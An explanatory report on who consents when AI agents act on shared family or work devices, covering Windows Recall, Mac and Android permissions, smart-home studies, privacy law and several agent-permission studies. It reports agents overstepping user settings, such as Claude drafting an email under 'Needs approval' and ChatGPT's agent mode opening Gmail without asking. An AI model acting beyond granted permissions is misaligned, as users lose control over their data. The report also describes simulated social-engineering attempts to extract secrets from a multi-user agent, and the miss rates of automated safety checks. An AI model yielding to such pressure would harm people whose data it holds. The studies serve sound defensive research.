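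Even when the duty begins, employers will have to notify workers but won't need their agreement, and the duty may not cover Daniel's agent. An assistant that only drafts his letters is not a high-risk system under this list. It could become one if the company used it to rate his work, and from December 2027 the company would have to tell him before doing so. Until then, he depends on his works council, if he has one, and on general data protection law, which already requires employers to explain what data they collect and why.

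## Designs that ask each user separately

Some software leaves the decision to each user, even at work. The clearest commercial example is Windows Recall, which saves images of the screen so that people can later search for things they have seen. Other systems divide the decision between administrator and user differently, and five questions help to compare them:

- Who can make the feature available?
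- Who turns it on?
- Who can refuse?
- Who sees the refusal?
- What happens to data about other people?

### Windows Recall

On a PC that an organisation manages, Recall is absent until an administrator allows it. According to the January 2026 version of Microsoft's guide for IT administrators, the administrator has to set two policies. One makes Recall available, and the other lets people save images, which Microsoft calls snapshots. Neither policy starts the saving, because each employee has to opt in and can opt out at any time. On a home PC with the necessary AI chip, Recall is available from the start, but each account still has to opt in.

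People opt in to Recall by completing its set-up or turning it on in Settings. They must first register a face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. According to Microsoft's page for home users (May 2026 version), Windows checks their identity each time they open Recall or change its settings, and it ties the keys that decrypt the snapshots to their Windows Hello identity. Microsoft states that even administrators can't view another person's snapshots, so encryption protects Daniel's choice better than file permissions could.

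An earlier version of Recall, which researchers tested in spring 2024, let anyone using a PC easily copy everyone else's snapshots, even without administrator access, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, a news report from that June. It also kept a searchable record of people's activity in plain text. On the family PC, Leah could have read months of Maria's work. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought such a feature needed "incredibly careful communication, cybersecurity, engineering and implementation" and Recall had none of these, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Windows Recall* (2024).

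On 7 June 2024, Microsoft responded to critics with its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*. Recall would stay off unless a person chose to turn it on, Windows Hello would be compulsory, and Windows would decrypt snapshots only after the person had proved who they were. Microsoft then delayed the release twice, and ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that the final release required an explicit opt-in. The critics were mostly worried about theft, but the changes also let each person on a shared PC decide whether to use Recall.

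Daniel can refuse by doing nothing. His setting then looks the same as if he had never heard of Recall, and this neutral default would help someone with a controlling partner. But a taskbar icon appears when a person has turned on saving, so someone looking over his shoulder could tell whether he had opted in. An organisation also keeps some power over people who opt in, because Windows deletes their snapshots if an administrator withdraws permission for Recall.

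Recall protects people much less when somebody else decides to use it. It saves whatever is on the screen unless a filter blocks it. If Maria opts in and reads a message from Daniel, her snapshots will probably include his message, even though he has refused Recall in his own account. This is an inference from how Recall works, and it would also apply to a friend's photo or a colleague's document.

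The filters mostly protect the person who opted in. By default, Recall is designed to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers, and it doesn't save private browsing in supported browsers. Maria can exclude particular apps and websites, although parts of an excluded site may still be saved, for example from a background tab. She can also delete everything saved from one app or site. She can't filter out a person, so she would have to exclude her whole messaging app to keep Daniel's messages out.

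In the European Economic Area, people can also export their saved snapshots to apps and websites they trust, though on managed PCs an administrator has to allow this. Voss, who writes a personal blog, explains that Windows has to pass decrypted snapshots to an ordinary program to show them. That program runs with the user's normal privileges, outside the protected area that holds the keys. This suggests that malicious software already running in Maria's session might be able to read what she is viewing, though a blog is weaker evidence than a security audit.

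### Permissions on Macs and Android devices

Apple's macOS asks for permission for one app and one kind of data at a time, which is narrower than Recall's request. When an app first tries to read someone's calendar or contacts, or to use the camera or microphone, macOS shows a permission request and stores the answer for that account. Apple introduced most of these requests in 2018 and extended them to the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders in 2019. If Maria gives an assistant access to her Documents folder, Daniel still gets his own request when the same assistant tries to open his.

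Some more powerful permissions need an administrator, whose choice then applies to the whole Mac. They include Full Disk Access, which opens most of the files that macOS otherwise protects; Accessibility, which lets an app control other apps; and screen recording. An agent that clicks through programs for its user generally needs Accessibility and screen recording, so the administrator controls the permissions it most depends on. Daniel could decline to use the agent, but he couldn't switch off its device-wide permissions for his account alone.

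Apple's rules for managed Macs are closer to Recall's. An employer can deny an app access to the camera or microphone in advance, but it can't grant that access on an employee's behalf.

Android separates people more fully, because each user of a shared tablet has their own apps, files and online accounts. The owner creates the additional users, and each of them answers apps' permission requests separately. The separation is incomplete because when one user updates an app, it changes for everyone who has it. Maria could therefore install an update that adds an agent to an app Leah also uses, though Android would still ask Leah before the app used a kind of data she had not allowed. The owner can also delete another user's space and everything in it.

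A work profile applies the same idea to one person's phone. The employer controls the apps and data inside the profile, but if the employee owns the phone, the employer can't see personal photos or messages outside the profile. The employee can pause or delete the profile. Deleting it would remove work email from the phone, and the employer would probably notice because the work apps would stop connecting.

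On both systems, when Maria gives an app access to her contacts, the app also receives Daniel's phone number, and perhaps his birthday and address, because she saved them.

### Roles and voices in the home

Smart speakers can use voice recognition in place of a sign-in screen. Each person registers their voice and links it to their account. The speaker can then read out Daniel's calendar when he asks and withhold it when Leah does. Daniel can decide whether the speaker uses his calendar, but not whether it picks up his voice.

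Recognising people also requires more information about them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* warns that keeping information tied to the right person can increase the identifying data a system stores over time. For example, a household may have to give its speaker a record of Daniel's voice before the speaker can protect his privacy.

Google's early-access programme for its Home app notifies the rest of the household when one person opts in to experimental AI features. Household members can also check when scripted automations run. These measures do little for someone who objects. When one of the programme's cameras records a person alone, the AI description may include that person's name if the household has the face in its library of familiar faces. The system can also use televisions and games consoles to help work out whether anyone is at home. Leah would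 contribute to that information by turning on the television, without opting in to anything.

### What seven households did with their choices

*Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (Zeng and Roesner, 2019) describes a phone app built to learn which access controls people would choose at home. The app controlled smart lights, locks and other devices, and each member of a household had an account. An administrator could limit a device to particular people, to people near it, or to people who had an authorised person nearby, which might suit a child. Anyone without permission could ask for it, and the app sent the request to a more privileged user to approve or deny. The app also notified people when a device's state changed and named the person responsible when it could identify them.

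Seven households near Seattle, with 19 participants, used the app for three to four weeks in late 2018 and early 2019. Most tried the limits for a few days and then settled on the least restrictive setting. Only one household kept any limits, giving each of its three roommates sole control of the lights in their own bedroom. Nobody tried to break the rule, but one roommate still found it "comforting".

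Participants mostly said that they trusted one another. Limits also got in the way of ordinary tasks, such as turning off a light someone had forgotten. Complexity was another obstacle. Two households wanted to limit remote control by person as well as by device, so the researchers added this, and each device then needed three options for every user instead of three in total.

A system that asks each user separately can easily miss people who visit or help out, because nobody has set them up as users. One woman wanted her nanny to control the lights only while she was in the house, but adding the nanny to the app seemed too much effort. Another let her mother-in-law use an Amazon Echo, which controlled the same devices without checking who was speaking.

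The roles could also create the imbalance that separate accounts are supposed to reduce. One administrator gave her husband the role of a child because he had accidentally connected some devices several times and she didn't want him to change the settings. The study doesn't report that he minded. The app sent requests from restricted users to more privileged ones. Daniel needs the opposite, a request that Maria's agent has to send him before it uses something of his.

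The study is limited because its households volunteered, got on well and chose their own devices, many of them lights. People may care more about an agent reading their letters than about who controls a lamp. Zeng and Roesner did not design the app for abusive homes, and they point out that a malicious administrator could misuse its controls. Their evidence is strongest that happy households may leave detailed controls unused, so the default matters more than the number of options.

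Zeng and Roesner suggest prompting good habits instead of adding more rules. An app could ask "Are you sure?" before someone changes the lights in another person's bedroom. It could also encourage whoever installs the system to discuss the settings with the other users. Windows could similarly encourage Maria to talk to the other users when she clicks "Turn on", though this would only help if she were willing to do so.

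### When people's rules conflict

*KRATOS* (Sikder, Babun and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built on Samsung's SmartThings for households in which people do set rules and the rules clash. The owner has the highest rank and assigns ranks to the other users, who can write rules for each device. Kratos compares the rules and settles conflicts by rank.

Suppose Maria wants the thermostat between 60 and 70°F and Daniel wants it between 75 and 80°F. If Maria ranks higher, Kratos applies her range and tells them both. If they rank equally, it proposes a range between the two, 67 to 75°F, and applies it only if both agree. If they don't, it asks a higher-ranked user or administrator to decide. If they ranked equally but Daniel wanted 65 to 75°F, Kratos would set the thermostat to the overlap, 65 to 70°F, and notify them both.

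Sikder and colleagues collected rules from 43 smart-home users in 14 groups and ran them on a test system with 17 devices and sensors. Kratos resolved every conflict, with average times between 0.2 and 1.2 seconds depending on the type of scenario. It also detected all 50 violations that the researchers staged, such as a guest changing the thermostat outside the permitted hours. The results cover 219 sets of rules, although the paper's abstract gives 309.

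"Resolved" means that Kratos produced a rule it could enforce, so a system that always favoured the owner would also count as resolving every conflict. The researchers didn't measure whether the person who lost thought the outcome was fair, and they left usability tests in real homes for later work.

This method works less well for disagreements about agents than for disagreements about heating, because Maria and Daniel can compromise on a temperature, but an agent either reads Daniel's medical letter or doesn't. Also, if both parents were owners, nobody above them could settle a dispute. If only Maria were an owner, Kratos would give her the last word, and Daniel would be no better off than under the Windows switch.

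### One agent that serves several people

The designs described so far give each person an account or a rule, but an agent in a group chat may have to answer several people at once. South gives the example of a finance chief whose agent answers questions in a team channel. Because the agent has the finance chief's access to salary data, it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. A safer agent would use only information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see. South points out that there is no standard way to work out where their permissions overlap. More detailed access rules could help, but they are complex to implement.

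The same thing could happen in a family chat. If Maria's agent used everything she can see to answer a question there, it might tell Leah what Daniel's doctor had written to both parents.

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, tried to solve this by taking decisions about permission away from the language model. Their software wraps four steps around it:

1. A Gatekeeper reads a list of who may see what, written in advance, and fixes each user's permissions.
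2. A Mediator, which uses a language model, plans how to treat each person, for example by refusing politely and offering other help.
3. A separate Worker for each person, also a language model, writes the reply without seeing the other users' conversations.
4. A ComplianceChecker, made of ordinary program code, searches each reply for protected text. If the reader may not see that text, the checker replaces the reply with a refusal.

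The researchers tested this with four models in simulated conversations from the Muses-Bench benchmark, comparing it with a single agent that handled everyone together. Some simulated users tried to get a secret by claiming false authority, applying pressure or playing a role. In the table, "leaks" means the share of unauthorised users who received the secret, and "served" means the share of authorised users who got what they were entitled to.

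| Model | Leaks, single agent | Leaks, Harness-MU before its final check | Leaks, Harness-MU | Served, single agent | Served, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0% | 60% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 72% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | 6.1% | 0% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% | 26% | 59% |

Harness-MU leaked none of the secrets, but its perfect score was almost guaranteed because the benchmark counts a leak when a reply contains the protected text, and the ComplianceChecker searches for the same text. If the protected text were "oncology appointment", neither the benchmark nor the ComplianceChecker would flag a reply that Daniel was "seeing a cancer specialist". Without the final check, separate Workers leaked about as often as the single agent did. Their main benefit was that the system refused far fewer legitimate requests.

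Harness-MU also depends on someone writing the list. In a company, that could be the IT department. In a family, it would probably be Maria, and information about Daniel's illness would be protected only if she had thought to include it. When instructions conflict, the system follows the person with the most authority, so a family would also have to rank its members by authority.

Its refusals can also reveal that someone is withholding information. The Mediator and the Workers are instructed not to reveal that other people have access, but the ComplianceChecker's fixed reply includes the sentence "You don't appear to be on the authorized list for this resource." If Maria asked about Daniel's Thursday and got that reply, she would learn that he was keeping something from her.

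All the users were simulated, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real organisations have vaguer roles and more informal authority. Families have even fewer written roles. The approach also uses much more computing, because each person needs a separate reply. However, the DeepSeek version finished 11 per cent sooner than the single agent because the Workers ran in parallel.

### The designs compared

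Some entries about who sees a refusal are inferences from how the systems work. The last column covers people who didn't make the choice themselves.

| Design | Who makes it available | Who turns it on | Who can refuse | Who sees a refusal | Data about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Recall | Administrator at work; available from the start on suitable home PCs | Each user, with Windows Hello | Each user, by doing nothing | Anyone who can see that user's screen | Saved if it appears on screen and no filter catches it |
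| Mac permissions | Whoever installs the app | Each user for folders, calendar and camera; an administrator for device-wide permissions | Each user, except for device-wide permissions | Anyone who opens that user's settings | Included in whatever the user shares |
| Android users | The device's owner, who adds users | Each user, app by app | Each user | Anyone who opens that user's settings | Included in whatever the user shares |
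| Android work profile | Employer | Employee, on a phone they own | Employee, who loses the work apps | Employer | Employer controls what is in the profile |
| Google's experimental home features | Google, to homes with a suitable subscription | One household member | Nobody else in the home | No refusal to see; the others only get a notice | Cameras may describe and name people |
| Zeng and Roesner's app | Household administrator | Administrator sets the limits | A user can ignore the app but can't lift a limit | Not tested | Notices can show who used a device |
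| Kratos | Owner | Each user writes rules | Depends on rank | The people in conflict | People without an account have no rules |
| Harness-MU | Whoever runs the agent | Whoever writes the list | Nobody, unless the list allows it | The person who asked, through the fixed reply | Protected only if listed |

Recall gives each user the most control over their own account, but it does little for the other people whose messages and photos appear on the screen. Harness-MU comes closest to protecting information about those other people, but it doesn't let them decide anything.

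### The same rule on the family PC

Suppose Microsoft replaced the agent switch it described in late 2025 with Recall's rule, under which an administrator allows agents and each user decides whether to opt in. On Monday, Maria would allow agents on the family PC and opt in herself. Leah would opt in the next day with her fingerprint. Daniel would do nothing, so no agent could start in his account.

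This design would settle the complaint that Maria had agreed on Daniel's behalf. She could still keep agents off the machine if she thought them unsafe, and Daniel could decline them without stopping Leah from using them. Maria could not lock agents on for Daniel, though an employer can do this with Cowork.

Daniel could already refuse agents in the December 2025 preview, so the main gain would come from checking his identity. A fingerprint check would make it harder for Maria to sign in as Daniel and answer for him. It would still be possible, because Windows Hello also uses a PIN, and someone who knew Daniel's PIN could probably add their own fingerprint.

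The rule would be less convenient for the family. Three people would have to go through set-up instead of one, and the PC would need a fingerprint reader or a suitable camera. Zeng and Roesner's findings from households suggest that some people wouldn't bother. If Leah found it quicker to borrow Maria's account, Maria would again be choosing for both of them. The rule would work best if opting in took seconds and signing in to one's own account took no longer than borrowing someone else's. Maria might also want a say before a much younger child opted in, so the rule would need an exception for parents.

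Leah's agent could still open the tax papers that Daniel left in the Public folder. Windows records which account owns a file, so an agent could close part of this gap by skipping files whose owner had not opted in. Maria's agent would then also skip a shopping list that Daniel had written, and the protection would end if Maria saved her own copy of his papers.

Windows could also ask Daniel about a particular file. South describes a standard method for an agent to pause and request approval on a separate, trusted device. Maria's agent could use it to send a request to Daniel's phone, even though she was at the keyboard. He could then share the shopping list and refuse the tax papers, but she would have to wait for his answer and would see a refusal.

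Withdrawing permission later would be harder than refusing at the start. South warns that when an agent has passed its access on to other agents, there is no reliable way to cancel all of it at once. He suggests limiting how many times each grant can be used, so that less damage is done if permission is withdrawn late. For example, Daniel could let an agent read a document once instead of giving it open-ended access.

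Any version of the rule would still leave out Daniel's messages in Maria's account, and the friend whose letters he keeps.

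## Does being asked amount to consent?

Asking each user for consent protects them only if they make a decision when they answer. The administrator's choice and individual agreement views both rest on the assumption that they do. If people approve requests without taking them in, Daniel's own "yes" protects him little better than Maria's click did.

### What agents ask, and whether the answer holds

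Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They looked at what each agent let a user permit or forbid, then checked whether its behaviour matched the settings.

| Agent | When it asked | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, a chatbot connected to other services | Before using a tool marked "Needs approval", but not every time | Stop the unannounced approvals without cutting off the tool |
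| Claude Cowork, on the desktop | Before gaining access to a folder, for example | Take the access back within the app |
| ChatGPT in chat mode | Before every action that a permission covered | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT in agent mode, which controls a remote browser | Never | Set any permissions for the browser |
| Codex, a coding agent | By default; an optional AI reviewer could answer instead | Use the reviewer for some tools and not others |

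Users' permission choices did not always control what the agents did. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their instructions. A draft does little harm, but the setting's name implied that Claude would ask first. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail through its browser, although chat mode required approval for such access.

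Withdrawing permission could be harder than granting it. A new Cowork session started without earlier permissions, but an old session kept its folder access when someone reopened it. On a shared family account, Leah could presumably reopen Maria's session and use the access Maria had granted.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems that researchers have proposed. Twelve enforce a user's limits through fixed rules or by asking the user, and both methods are more predictable than having another AI model judge each action. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later. The findings on commercial products come from observing closed products from outside, and they change quickly.

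### How people answer

Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions begin with these requests switched off, which Anthropic says is unsafe in most situations in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for harmless commands. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests.

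The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The low stakes could explain why so few testers refused, but repetition is a more likely cause of the decline, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

People describe their own habits more generously. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

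Daniel and Leah are not programmers, so the closest evidence for them comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

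Participants who had to answer a request for every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unnecessary ones. They were clearly making decisions, but 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need for the day's tasks. The actions had no real consequences, and nobody had to answer more than 18 requests.

People also misjudge what data an agent needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which service. Some requests covered data that the task did not require, and every request carried a warning that this could happen. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. They did choose to share it, but their choice was based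 on a mistake about what the task required.

A request can contain too little information for even an attentive person to know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, people had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the file contains. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often requests work.

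### Why agents make asking harder

A phone app typically needs a few things, such as the camera or the user's location, so the phone can ask about each. Wu and colleagues explain why this doesn't work for agents. Asking at installation requires someone to know in advance what the software will need, but an agent works that out as it goes. Asking at each step would interrupt the user so often that there would be little point in delegating the task.

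Suppose Maria asks an agent to organise her mother's birthday weekend. It might check her calendar, search old messages for her brother's new address, open last year's hotel invoice and write to six relatives. Nobody could have listed all these steps beforehand, because the agent looks for the invoice only after it finds that the first hotel is full. The system can ask Maria for permission at each step, perhaps a dozen times, or ask once for permission to do the whole task.

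A broad permission request can cover actions the user never agreed to. *Options, Not Clicks* replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and found 291 steps that went beyond what the user had authorised. A standing "Always Allow" permission flagged none of them. In one session, the user had agreed to an agent working in one project's folder, but the agent later deleted a folder belonging to another project. Permission to use a tool doesn't distinguish between those actions. In Windows, "Allow Always" is similarly broad because it gives an agent access to all six personal folders for any later task.

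Asking small questions can also fail, because steps that seem harmless can add up to something the user would have refused. Maria might let the agent read her brother's message about his divorce because it also contains his address, and then let it email the relatives. She could approve both requests without learning that the email mentions the divorce. Information-flow control could catch this by tracking where sensitive data goes, as the system in *Options, Not Clicks* does.

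Withdrawing consent later may not remove much of what an agent has already stored. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one person's information is difficult to delete because an agent's stored experience is hard to separate from what it needs to keep working. If Daniel let an agent read his calendar for one trip and then chose "Never allow", the agent would lose access to the calendar but might keep a note that he sees a specialist every Thursday.

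### Asking only about serious steps

One remedy is to ask less often and save the questions for steps that matter. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of requests about single actions but 39 per cent of proposed plans. Some of those rejections may be requests for changes, but they show that people engage with a question about the whole job. Timing matters too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming at the end.

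Jenkins and colleagues suggest requiring people to prove their identity before especially sensitive steps, and asking only when an agent leaves its expected path. Where to set the threshold is still an open question.

Increasingly, another AI model decides which of an agent's steps are serious. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automated check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the human testers did. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and small teams.

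The same idea did much worse in *Options, Not Clicks*, where an earlier version of auto mode flagged only six of the 291 steps that exceeded the user's permission. The two results are compatible because the check looked for dangerous actions, and most of the 291 steps were ordinary actions in a place the user had not agreed to. Anthropic says that auto mode now also checks whether actions match what the user intended, so it might do better.

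An automated check can therefore make people safer without giving them more of a say. It also seems unlikely to help Daniel much. Anthropic says the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If Maria's agent summarised a letter about Daniel's health from her Downloads folder, that would be none of these.

### Limits set in advance

People could instead set rules before an agent starts, while they have time to think about what it may do. Yan tested this with a third group of participants, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent was running.

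This group approved 67 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve every action. Overall, it blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps having set rules made people feel they had already been careful. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that a system protects them.

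Choosing "never" for private information would not have blocked anything the tasks required, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The other 25 chose sensibly, because they couldn't know in advance what the tasks would require, and Maria would face the same uncertainty.

Narrower limits may work better. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* lets a person approve one file, the folder around it or the whole project, and asks again when the agent goes further. Participants gave lasting approvals in 46 per cent of their decisions, compared with 13 per cent under the usual buttons, and 42 per cent of actions went ahead without a question. The system caught 278 of the 291 steps in the replayed sessions. Participants could also add rules in their own words, and the system enforced 45 of 48 correctly. One of the three failures was "don't touch my photos", which sounds like a rule a family would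 write.

Plain-language limits also have to be easy to remove. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule" and the system turns this into a formal permission. If an earlier permission covers the same dates, deleting the new one may not end the access. Users have to keep track of these overlaps, and could believe they had withdrawn consent when they hadn't.

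### An assistant that answers for the user

Wu and colleagues propose handing the decisions to a permission assistant that learns from a person's past answers and from those of similar people. Their assistant predicted participants' choices with 85 per cent accuracy, getting about one in seven wrong. Its accuracy was 67 per cent when it had no record of the person's earlier answers.

Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. The assistant learns from what people chose, and participants often shared data that the task did not need. An assistant that copied them perfectly would repeat their mistakes without giving them another chance to notice. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

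Preferences also depend on context. Wu and colleagues stress that their participants were often consistent within one area of life, such as entertainment. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, emphasises that one person may share their location with one app and refuse it to another. Both patterns appear in the data, but participants were least consistent about travel, finance and shopping, where a wrong guess could do the most harm.

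Many people may welcome such help anyway. Xu and Li (*From Fragmentation to Integration*, 2026) showed 116 people in the US nine ideas for agents that manage a person's privacy. The three favourites all dealt with information that people had already shared, and participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. An agent that deletes old posts could save someone weeks of work, but it would have to read most of what it was protecting, and it couldn't make other people or agents forget what the posts had revealed.

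### Whom the request reaches

All of these remedies would improve Maria's decisions about her own agent, but Daniel still wouldn't be asked when the agent reads his messages to her. Only one of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed considered a malicious user in a system that several people share. Yan's experiment also left out the people who had written the private messages. It counted an approval to read those messages as a mistake because the task didn't require it.

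The person at the keyboard may still think of others. Wu and colleagues' participants withheld a child's name 65 per cent of the time when a task needed it, but their own social security number only 46 per cent of the time. A request that named the people affected, such as "This folder includes letters from Daniel", might encourage the same care for an adult. This is a guess, since none of these studies tested it. Such a request also wouldn't protect Daniel if Maria wanted to know what was in the letters.

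Jenkins and colleagues say that agents acting for several people will need ways to negotiate consent as a group. But asking Daniel as well would again create too many requests. Everyone who writes to him may have an agent, and if each agent had to ask him before using a message he had sent, he would get far more requests than Maria does. He would probably start approving them without reading them, or need an assistant of his own to answer them.

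## Whose consent the law asks for

When Maria's agent reads Daniel's messages in her account, Windows has no reason to prompt him for permission. Lawmakers and judges decided whose permission counts on a shared device before agents existed, in disputes about cookies, police searches and smart speakers. Their answers differ, but each gives Daniel a say in only some situations.

### The subscriber or the user

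The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, and the UK regulations that implement it, restrict when companies can store information on someone's device or read what is already there. According to the ICO's *What are the PECR rules?*, these rules, best known for cookie banners, also cover phone apps, smart TVs and connected cars. Unless an exception applies, the company must explain what it wants to do and get consent from the "subscriber or user".

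The ICO defines a subscriber as whoever is billed for the service, such as the internet connection, and a user as whoever is operating the device. Neither definition mentions an administrator. If Daniel pays for the broadband and Leah is using the PC, Maria is neither subscriber nor user, even though only she can change the PC's settings.

The word "or" in "subscriber or user" suggests that one person's consent is enough. The ICO's page does not explain whose wishes prevail if the subscriber accepts and the user refuses. In its 2012 guidance on cookies, the ICO acknowledged that a website often cannot tell the two apart, and treated valid consent from either as sufficient. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rule and moved the exceptions into a new schedule but kept the phrase "subscriber or user", leaving the question open. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect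 on 5 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Key Data Protection Changes Under The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

These rules could cover an agent that sends a document from the family PC to its developer's servers, because the developer would gain access to information stored on the device. But companies don't need consent for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service someone has requested. If Maria asks an agent to sort her receipts, reading her folder is probably necessary for that. A letter about Daniel in the same folder makes no difference under this rule, because the rule protects the device and not the people its files describe. The rules predate agents, so applying them this way is an inference.

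### The person the data concerns

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whom files describe. A company that reads data from a device has to consider the device rules first and then the GDPR, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the ICO's draft guidance. Under the UK version, consent is a person's agreement to the processing of personal data "relating to him or her", so Maria can consent for her own data but not for Daniel's. The ICO adds that continuing to use a website does not count as consent, so Daniel would not consent merely by using the PC after Maria had changed the setting.

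The GDPR doesn't always require consent, however. A company can rely on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, as employers often do. Daniel could object to this use of his data if he knew about it. Health information needs a further justification, so legitimate interests alone would not be enough for the letter about his illness.

Maria herself probably has no duties under the GDPR, which does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". That is why nobody needs a legal basis for keeping an address book or photo album. The exemption is sensible, but it also covers much of what one relative might do with another's data.

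The EU's Court of Justice has limited the exemption in two main cases. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a website, including one colleague's foot injury. The court held that publishing information to an unlimited audience was not a household activity. In 2014 it ruled that the exemption did not cover a camera that František Ryneš, a Czech man, had installed after attacks on his home, because the camera also filmed the footpath and the house opposite. The court accepted, however, that he might have a legitimate interest in protecting his family. By this reasoning, a camera in Maria's hallway probably falls within the exemption, but a doorbell camera that films the street does not.

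According to the GDPR's preamble, the exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the tools. This may help Daniel less than it appears to, because a company can argue that it only processes data on its customer's instructions. Maria, as the customer, would then be responsible for finding a legal basis, but she is exempt, so nobody would have to justify the processing to Daniel. The argument would fail if the company used the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, because it would then need a legal basis itself.

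### When one occupant lets the police in

American courts have dealt with shared consent most often in cases about police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching a home, but they don't need one if somebody with authority over the home agrees. The difficult cases involve homes that several people share.

In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a man suspected of bank robbery in the front yard of the house where he lived. Without asking him, they got permission to search from a woman who shared his bedroom, and found nearly $5,000 in the closet. The Supreme Court held that someone with "common authority" over a place can agree to a search that an absent occupant has not approved. The Court reasoned that people who share a space accept the risk that one of them will let others in.

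*Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) concerned a search that one occupant allowed and another, who was present, refused. Janet Randolph told police that her husband, Scott, used cocaine and that there was evidence in the house. Scott refused to let them search, but Janet agreed and took an officer to a bedroom, where he found a drinking straw with powder on it. The Supreme Court ruled that the search was unlawful as far as Scott was concerned, because a visitor would not normally walk in while one occupant was telling them to stay out. In 2014 the court decided that an objection no longer counts once police have lawfully arrested the objector and taken him away.

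A shared computer complicates this because its users may not share everything on it. In *Trulock v. Freeh*, Judge Legg (2001) describes how FBI agents questioned Linda Conrad, who lived with Notra Trulock, a former intelligence official. She told them that she and Trulock shared a computer but had separate files with separate passwords, and that neither knew the other's password. She then signed a form agreeing to a search of the house. According to the complaint, an agent looked at Trulock's protected files.

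The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that Conrad could not consent for those files. It compared them to a locked box in a shared room, because Trulock had protected them with a password and so had not accepted the risk that Conrad would open them. Trulock still lost that part of his lawsuit, mainly because officials have immunity unless they break clearly established law.

Passwords have protected people less in later cases. In *United States of America v. Frank Gary Buckner* (Judge Motz, 2007), a wife let police take a computer leased in her name. She used it only occasionally, to play solitaire, and did not know the password to her husband's files. She had no actual authority over those files, but the court upheld the search because the officers reasonably believed that she did. Their software had copied the drive without showing that any files were password-protected.

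The Tenth Circuit (2007) faced a similar problem in *United States v. Andrus*, in which a father agreed to a search of his adult son's computer and the police software accessed the files without checking for a password. The court upheld the search two to one, although the majority compared a computer with a password to a locked suitcase, according to commentary reproduced in Schneier's *Third Party Consent and Computer Searches*. The Seventh Circuit later accepted a partner's consent to the search of a "family computer" in the living room. FEDagent's *Seventh Circuit* reports that her children knew its long password but she did not.

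Objecting in person may not help with a computer either. In 2010 the Third Circuit declined to apply *Randolph* to a man who had objected when police took a shared computer containing his hard drive. He had left the drive in a machine without a password, and the other owner had agreed to let police take the computer.

Daniel's own Windows account resembles Trulock's protected files, but Maria, as an administrator, can open Daniel's folders without his password, which Conrad could not do with Trulock's. A court could conclude that she has joint access to everything, or that his password still showed an intention to keep her out. The Public folder is an easier case because anyone who uses it has chosen to share.

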